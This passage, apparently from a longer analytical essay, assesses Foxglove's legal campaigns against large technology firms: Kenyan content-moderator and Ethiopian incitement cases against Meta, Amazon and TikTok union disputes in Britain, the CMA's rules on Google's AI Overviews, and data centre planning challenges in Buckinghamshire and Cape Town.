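The Kenyan moderators do well on legal argument. Ongaya's reasoning resembles that of the British Supreme Court in 2021, when it gave more weight to Uber's actual control over its drivers than to the company's contracts. Meakin calls that judgment an important step but warns against overstating it, because it had not solved the drivers' material problems. The Kenyan cases have struggled with institutional capacity. Four and a half years after Motaung filed, no court has decided whether Sama and Meta treated him unlawfully or whether the non-disclosure agreements are valid. His political aim, a union, has also suffered in being turned into legal claims, as his lawyers have spent much of their time arguing about whether a company with millions of Kenyan users is present in Kenya.

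Legislators can also undo what courts decide. The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024 would shield international technology firms from Kenyan lawsuits over labour and human-rights violations, according to *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown* (Mutura, 2025). Thirty-five tech workers have challenged the bill in the High Court. They allege that Meta and Sama lobbied for it after losing their appeal, and that President William Ruto promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). The bill's sponsor, Senator Aaron Cheruiyot, says Kenyan labour law would still apply to employment disputes (*Fury erupts over Bill silencing tech workers' rights*, The Standard). That would be of limited help to the moderators, who still need to establish which company the labour law applies to. The Senate has called the workers' petition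 premature because the National Assembly had not yet debated the bill.

Meta can also send the work elsewhere. Its move from Sama to Majorel, whatever the reason for it, shows how quickly a platform can change contractors, and *Wellbeing in Crisis*, a student policy report by Heyworth, names Accra in Ghana alongside Nairobi as one of Meta's key outsourcing locations. Moderators need to know local languages, but that doesn't necessarily keep the work in Nairobi. Sama brought people there from across Africa, and another firm could presumably bring together speakers of the same languages in another city.

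Kenyan law may yet offer workers a route that does not depend on identifying the "true employer". Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a court, in a separate case, held that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements at the workplace. If that ruling holds, it could help a moderators' union more than another argument about who signed the contracts.

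### The claim over incitement in Ethiopia

Foxglove also supports a Kenyan case against Meta that is unrelated to employment. In November 2021, during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, a group of men followed the chemistry professor Meareg Amare home and shot him dead. Three weeks earlier, Facebook users had begun to denounce him as a Tigrayan with links to the rebels. His son Abrham Meareg sued Meta in December 2022, together with Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group. Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty International, says that similar posts made it unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia. The plaintiffs argue that Facebook's algorithms amplified the hatred, and they want a fund for victims and enough moderators who know the region's languages.

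Meta again argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the case, and that Facebook's terms of service send disputes to American courts. The High Court disagreed in April 2025. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) explains that the court relied on Facebook having a content review centre in Nairobi when the claimants filed. The moderators' office therefore helped give Facebook's users a court to sue in, even though Meta denied employing anyone who worked there. This also gives a company a reason to put its next office in another country.

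The case is still at an early stage. The court was due on 12 November 2026 to hear Meta's objections to new evidence. The case matters for the theory because it directly challenges what the platform does to the public, which a dispute over wages addresses only indirectly. The two kinds of dispute can also overlap, since a moderators' union could easily share the victims' demand for more and better-qualified moderators.

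### Amazon and TikTok in Britain

Amazon's workers in Coventry already had a union, the GMB, and it was clear that Amazon employed them. They wanted Amazon to recognize the union, which would have obliged the company to bargain with it. Foxglove supported their strikes and their campaign in the 2024 recognition ballot, which they lost by 27 votes, according to Foxglove.

Foxglove says that Amazon "fought a dirty campaign" and that it is hard to imagine the company winning a fair one. The union lost by 27 votes, so the result would have been reversed if 14 people had changed their minds. Amazon's tactics could easily have been decisive, but so could many other factors, including the union's own mistakes, and the narrow margin does not show that Amazon put unfair pressure on workers. Even a win would have been a limited check on the company, because a union recognized through the statutory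 process can require an employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays but nothing else.

More than 900 workers joined a legal challenge to one of Amazon's tactics, a QR code that Foxglove describes as a one-click way to leave the union. An employer that makes it that easy to resign is plainly not neutral. That does not by itself make the code unlawful, since workers are free to leave a union and Amazon could say it was only helping them do so. The claim presumably depends on whether the code amounted to pressure or an inducement.

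Foxglove and thousands of its supporters also asked the new Labour government to change the law. Foxglove counts the Employment Rights Bill, since passed as the Employment Rights Act 2025, as a success, and says the changes "should prevent many of the tactics" that Amazon used. Meakin has this kind of gain in mind when he says a movement can lose and still be effective, and it could help workers far beyond Coventry. But Labour had promised before it took office to make union recognition easier, and large unions were pressing for the same thing. Coventry gave them a vivid example, but the reform might well have happened without Foxglove.

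In 2026, Foxglove backed legal claims in London by two groups of TikTok workers, and both are continuing. In one case, according to Foxglove, TikTok announced mass redundancies among its moderators seven days before they were due to vote on forming a union. In the other, workers say TikTok fired them for supporting those colleagues and for organizing a union in their own team. The timing of the redundancies is suspicious, but large companies usually plan redundancies over months, so internal records from before the union drive will probably matter more than the date of the announcement.

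Automation makes such cases harder and may be the most serious long-term threat to the strategy. If software can do much of the moderating, a company has a lawful reason to cut jobs, and the remaining workers have less leverage. A court can compensate workers for unlawful treatment, but it cannot make a company depend on their labor. Foxglove's best answer is that AI also requires outsourced workers, as the ChatGPT workers at the Nairobi meeting show. That helps only if there are enough such jobs and the workers who do them are hard to replace.

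### Barriers in British courts

British procedure also makes these claims expensive to bring. In *Empowering people to hold tech accountable*, published by the London think tank IPPR in November 2026, Swee Leng Harris argues that the rules on who may sue and who pays reinforce corporate power. Campaign groups often bring judicial reviews against the government in their own names, as the migrants' charity did over the visa tool. But the claimant against a technology company usually has to be someone the company harmed, who may still need the job. Harris wants Parliament to give campaign groups similar standing to sue these companies.

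Harris also proposes "opt-out" collective claims, in which one claimant represents everybody affected except those who choose to leave. More than 900 people joined the Coventry challenge, but a worker who feared Amazon's reaction could have stayed out of it. An opt-out procedure would include that worker without requiring them to come forward.

A claimant who loses in the civil courts usually has to pay much of the winner's legal bill, and one large bill could consume Foxglove's reserves. Harris would cap these costs in public-interest cases, as courts already can in judicial review. A Supreme Court decision in 2023 made it harder for commercial investors to fund claims. IPPR also supports changing the law in response, and regulating these investors to protect claimants. Harris thinks ministers could start quickly by using secondary legislation to give campaign groups standing under data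 protection and digital markets law. The full set of proposals, including collective claims for workers, would need new legislation and the cooperation of several departments.

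## Concentrated corporate power over AI

Changing the court rules would make technology companies easier to sue without reducing their size, which Foxglove considers a problem in itself. Foxglove argues that five companies (Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) are richer and more powerful than many countries and crush attempts to regulate them. It wants to stop these companies from buying their competitors and to break up those already "too big for most democratic instruments to control".

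Foxglove's argument is more political than economic. Competition authorities usually ask whether a dominant company raises prices or makes its products worse. Foxglove would presumably object even to a monopoly with low prices and excellent products if the company could ignore the law or get it changed. But Foxglove's statement of this position does not specify the size at which a company becomes too powerful, or which parts of Google or Amazon should become separate businesses.

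On AI, Foxglove has concentrated on what tech companies need from other people, chiefly journalism for their products, land for data centres, and electricity to run them. None of the achievements it lists involves breaking up a company or blocking a takeover. This focus makes sense for a small organization. Foxglove has no obvious way to stop Google from building a model, but publishers own the articles Google summarizes, and public authorities decide who may build in the green belt, the protected land around English cities.

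Foxglove does not appear to have taken a public position on catastrophic risk from AI, regulating frontier models (the most capable ones) or pausing their development. By contrast, four other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in November 2026 to freeze frontier development, as Nagle (2026) reports in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*.

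### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google puts above the links in its search results. Google draws on news articles to write them, and a reader who gets the answer from the summary has less reason to click on an article. According to Foxglove's *Google’s news-stealing chatbot is pinching 79% of traffic from real journalists* (2025), a publisher could keep its work out of the summaries only by leaving Google search. Google has about 90 per cent of the search market, so few publishers could realistically leave.

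Foxglove complained about Google's AI Overviews to Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), together with the Independent Publishers Alliance and the campaign group Movement for an Open Web. The complaint, *Google's Interference with Freedom of Speech and Consumer Access to News* (Foxglove, 2025), is dated 30 June and also asks the European Union to act. (*Google's AI Overviews pose a threat to independent journalism* (Independent Media Association, 2025) dates a complaint to 27 May and names Prospect Magazine as a partner, so there may have been an earlier filing.) The three groups wanted interim measures, which are temporary orders a regulator can make before it finishes investigating. *Urgent bid lodged with UK regulator to stop Google AI Overviews* (Tobitt, 2025) reported that they accused Google of "serious irreparable harm" to the British news industry.

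The most striking figure in Foxglove's campaign was a 79 per cent loss of traffic. Foxglove first presented it as the share of traffic from news searches that publishers could lose. A year later, *UK regulator says Google must give journalists opt-out from AI theft* (Foxglove, 2026) described "drops of up to 79%" in traffic to publishers' websites, which sounds like a measured loss across the whole site. AI Overviews very likely do reduce publishers' readership, but 79 per cent is the top of a range, and it comes from research that Foxglove itself commissioned from the search analytics firm Authoritas for the case.

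A hypothetical example shows why publishers felt trapped. Suppose a newspaper gets 100,000 visits a month from people searching for news on Google, and Overviews reduce those visits by the full 79 per cent. The newspaper keeps 21,000 visits if it stays in search and none if it leaves. So it stays, Google gets its articles without paying, and the newspaper cannot credibly threaten to withdraw them unless Google pays.

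A 2024 law lets the CMA designate a company as having "strategic market status", meaning substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity, and then set rules for its conduct. The CMA designated Google in October 2025 and imposed rules on how Google treats publishers on 3 June 2026. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their content in generative AI, explain how it uses that content, and supply figures on how users engage with it. Google must also take reasonable steps to credit publishers clearly and accurately and give users a way to reach the source.

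Under the CMA's full decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the controls cover both training a model and "grounding", in which the model looks up articles to answer a particular query. Google may not push a site down the ordinary search results because it opted out. Most of the duties were due to take effect on 3 December 2026, and Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from the summaries.

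Google responded that it was already testing an opt-out. According to The Law Reporters' *Google Must Let UK Publishers Opt Out of AI Search*, sites that use it will get no traffic from AI Overviews or AI Mode, Google's conversational search, but will keep their ordinary listings. Google plans to offer the controls worldwide, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*. But it told the CMA that an outside audit would be inefficient and disproportionate.

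Foxglove welcomed the rules but thinks they are too slow and rely too much on trusting Google. The CMA dropped a plan for an initial independent audit and will rely first on Google's own compliance reports, which Curling said would let Google "mark its own homework". The CMA can still commission an independent report if it has concerns. It also refused to make Google use separate crawlers (programs that collect web pages) for search and AI. Separate crawlers would let a publisher monitor each kind of visit. The CMA thought they would be about as effective as the controls but less proportionate, and pointed out that somebody would still have to check what Google did with the pages internally. That point makes Foxglove's complaint about the audit look stronger, since publishers cannot check Google's internal use themselves.

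The opt-out may also help publishers less than Foxglove suggests by calling it a success. The newspaper in the example lost readers because a summary answered their questions and pushed its link down the page. If it opts out, Google can write the summary from a rival's report of the same story, and the 79,000 lost visits may never come back. Publishers would probably have to opt out in large numbers, or have stories that nobody else has, before Google had much reason to pay them. In July 2026, Foxglove's two partners in the complaint joined a letter arguing that the rules left a fundamental competition problem unresolved, according to the Independent Media Association's *Publishers urge CMA to rethink Google AI Overviews rules*.

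It is hard to say how much Foxglove contributed, because the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian's owner and several trade bodies pressed the CMA for strong rules during its consultation. But Foxglove and its partners had complained months before the CMA proposed any rules, and they had asked for the opt-out that the CMA eventually required.

### The Buckinghamshire data centre

Foxglove's first data centre case concerned a plan by the developer Greystoke to build a 90-megawatt "hyperscale" data centre, the industry's term for the largest kind, on a former landfill site at Woodlands Park in Iver, next to the M25 motorway west of London. Buckinghamshire Council refused a first scheme in September 2022 and a second in June 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government ‘blindly accepted’ Iver datacentre environmental assurances, it is claimed*. Ministers upheld the first refusal, but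 after the second, the new Labour government took over Greystoke's appeal and granted outline permission on 9 July 2025. The planning minister, Matthew Pennycook, made the decision on behalf of Angela Rayner, then secretary of state, according to the housing ministry's decision letter (MHCLG, 2025).

Large developments in England may need an environmental impact assessment, a formal study of their likely effects. Officials "screen" a project first and can skip the study if they expect no significant effects. The council and the planning inspectorate both decided this project did not need one. They relied on Greystoke's assurances about, among other things, air-cooled servers that would use very little water and an industry pact on buying low-carbon energy.

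The permission did not oblige Greystoke to keep all of these promises. In effect, officials had decided that the project needed no study because the promised measures would keep its effects small, yet they allowed Greystoke to build it even if it dropped some of them. This reasoning was flawed, because without a promised measure the effects might be large, and nobody would have studied them.

Foxglove and the climate charity Global Action Plan went to court in August 2025, and more than 900 people gave over £22,500 towards the case. On 19 January 2026, three days before the first hearing, government lawyers accepted that the decision contained a "serious logical error" and that the court should quash it.

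Foxglove's side had spotted the flaw in the approval, but the government conceded largely because of a precedent from another case. In September, the government had defended the decision by arguing that officials could still secure the measures later, when they approved the detailed plans. The Supreme Court then ruled in *CG Fry*, a case about when developers must deal with nutrient pollution, and the government concluded that its defence no longer worked, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Government concedes judicial review over “serious logical error” in data centre approval*.

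The government did not concede the claimants' other arguments. One was that officials should have considered the emissions from running the computers, which is much closer to Foxglove's real concern. Another was that Greystoke's energy statement covered only the administrative parts of the building, which would mean it left out most of the electricity use.

Greystoke continued to defend the claim without the government. On 22 January the High Court allowed the claim to proceed on all grounds, according to *Government admits to “serious error” as permission granted for legal case* (2026) by Leigh Day, the claimants' solicitors. This meant only that the court thought the claim arguable. In April Greystoke accepted that it would have to make its environmental measures binding through a contract with the council, so the court seems never to have ruled on the emissions argument.

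### What the case changed

Foxglove says Greystoke's concession "establishes the precedent" that developers' environmental promises must be enforceable, but like the other concessions Foxglove has won, it binds no court. The law firm Gowling WLG called the government's retreat "a procedural capitulation" and saw no change in the government's support for data centres. That seems right, because ministers admitted a mistake in how they had approved one project and can avoid it when they approve the next.

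However, Gowling WLG also advised developers to assume that a hyperscale centre needs an environmental impact assessment, and to make any promised measures legally binding before the decision. This advice is quite close to what Foxglove means by a precedent. Lawyers who want to keep their clients out of court can spread a rule even if no judge has made it, at least while developers still expect to be sued.

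Gowling WLG also expected the court to quash the permission and the government then to refuse the scheme, which it thought could delay Greystoke by two years or more. In April, Greystoke was still seeking to build the data centre, which residents did not want, according to Global Action Plan's *Landmark data centre case sets precedent for binding environmental protections* (2026). It is unclear whether the court formally quashed the permission. Leigh Tugwood, who co-chairs the local residents' association, called holding developers to their word "the bare minimum". Tugwood and Global Action Plan both want a moratorium on new data centres.

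Foxglove has been a little more cautious about a pause. In August 2026 the Green Party called for the brakes to be put on new data centres. Curling replied that any action to pause or slow construction was "positive", but that the authorities already had the power to impose conditions (Hegarty, 2026, *Foxglove comment on UK Green Party’s call*). At a minimum, she wanted every developer of a hyperscale centre to build enough new renewable energy and storage to power it fully, and to commit not to drain local water supplies.

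The word "new" matters because a data centre that buys electricity from an existing wind farm leaves less of it for everyone else, who may then use more gas. A binding promise to buy clean power might therefore not reduce emissions at all. In its list of achievements, Foxglove goes further than Curling did and asks for the new supply to be on site. That would come close to banning data centres near London, because British solar panels produce only about a tenth of their rated output averaged over a year. A 90-megawatt centre running at full load would need around 900 megawatts of panels, covering well over ten square kilometres.

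Curling has also said that the hyperscale centres in the planning system would double Britain's electricity consumption if developers built them all. That probably won't happen, but officials who consider one project at a time could find each tolerable without ever assessing their total effect. In February 2026 Foxglove and five other groups asked the government for a way to make that assessment. Ministers had promised a national policy statement on data centres, but Curling saw no sign of it in August.

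### The case for building

The government classes data centres as critical national infrastructure. Pinewood Group, the film studio company behind another scheme in Iver, argues in *Pinewood Studios Data Centre* (2025) that its site will support national resilience and future technology growth. At Woodlands Park, ministers agreed that the development was needed and that no alternative site could meet the need. The government also told the Greens that there should be no "blank cheque for Big Tech" and that developers must plan to use clean power and use water responsibly. Supporters could add that refusing a site in Buckinghamshire does not remove the demand for computing, and that a company might instead build in a country with dirtier electricity.

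Ministers gave jobs more weight than almost anything else at Woodlands Park. According to Pegasus Group, Greystoke's planning consultants, they gave "substantial" weight to direct and indirect employment and only "limited" weight to temporary employment. Foxglove has worked with the Financial Times to challenge the government's job forecasts for its AI Growth Zones, areas chosen for AI data centres, and argues that hyperscale centres are unlikely to create thousands of jobs. If Foxglove is right, temporary jobs may have deserved the greater weight, since building a data centre generally takes many more people than running one.

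Foxglove's planning conditions could also work against its aim of reducing concentration. Google or Microsoft can afford a new wind farm, but a smaller rival might not, so strict rules could leave the largest companies with even more of the computing power. This doesn't justify letting developers pollute, but it does make planning conditions a poor substitute for competition policy.

### The Cape Town appeal

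Foxglove has taken a similar argument to South Africa, where it and the Housing Assembly objected to a plan by Equinix, an American company, for two data centres in Cape Town. The Housing Assembly represents people in informal settlements, backyard dwellings and other poor housing, and Daily Maverick (2026) describes it as the lawyers' primary client, with Foxglove second. Equinix wants 160 megawatts, nearly twice the Buckinghamshire figure, according to TechCentral's *Activists challenge 160MW Cape Town data centre project* (2026).

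The objectors say officials in Cape Town lacked key information on water and power, whereas those in Buckinghamshire had relied on promises that they did not enforce. In a submission on South African data centres, Foxglove (2026) argues that developers across the country withhold such figures as commercially confidential and that authorities approve projects without them. Foxglove's *US data centre gets approval in South Africa despite unknown impact* records that Cape Town's planning tribunal approved the scheme anyway. An appeal followed in September 2026, and the podcast notes for Tech Won't Save Us' *Taking Data Centers to Court* (2026) link it to an interview with Dark. The case tests whether a public authority can weigh a project's effects without knowing how much water and power it will use, which is a more basic question than the one in the British case.

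### Crider's case for restructuring markets

By 2025 Crider had concluded that lawsuits could not solve the underlying problem. She explained why on Computer Says Maybe, whose host, Alix Dunn, is a Foxglove director. While Foxglove was supporting the Kenyan moderators, Crider saw the industry promise the country jobs and push for a law to "undo our court wins by statute". She argued that a monopoly is intolerable because it becomes "a power bigger than your democracy itself" and its users end up following its laws.

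A small campaigning group cannot break up such a company. Crider thinks only states can, because they set the rules of the market, though she used to distrust state power. After leaving Foxglove, she joined the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly organization, and the Future of Tech Institute in Brussels, but remained on Foxglove's advisory council.

She now tries to persuade governments to use their existing powers to break up companies that control essential parts of the digital economy and then help alternatives grow, for instance by having local authorities favour local cloud providers. She urged the European Commission to act on its preliminary 2023 view that Google's advertising technology business probably needed breaking up. The podcast's historical example is from 1956, when the American government made the telephone monopoly AT&T open up the patents of its laboratory,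 Bell Labs. That remedy left AT&T intact for almost thirty more years, so it is better evidence for restructuring markets than for breaking companies up.

The Kenyan example does not show that companies can overturn any court decision by lobbying, which might make Foxglove's lawsuits look like a waste of effort. Legislators had not passed the bill, and appeal judges, rather than legislators, set aside the moderators' most important ruling. The objection about lobbying also applies to Crider's own remedy, since a company that will lobby against a court ruling will lobby much harder against its own breakup. The CMA would not make Google take even the smaller step of separating its crawlers.

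Crider's best answer is that the politics have changed. She thinks Europeans became far more worried about depending on American companies when technology executives lined up behind Donald Trump at his inauguration in January 2025. She also hopes for support from businesses that would gain commercially from ending those companies' dominance, such as news publishers and small cloud firms.

Her argument mostly fills a gap in Foxglove's strategy. Foxglove already wanted breakups and believed that court victories were not enough, but it had no clear account of how those victories would lead to breakups. The Google complaint suggests one. Parliament gave a regulator new powers, Foxglove and its partners brought it a problem and some evidence, and the resulting rules cover every publisher in Britain, whether or not it could afford to sue. If Crider is right, Foxglove should favour cases like this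 one, which give a regulator a reason to act, over cases that a company can settle without changing how it does business. It would still need to sue for people whom no regulator is likely to help soon, such as the moderators in Nairobi.
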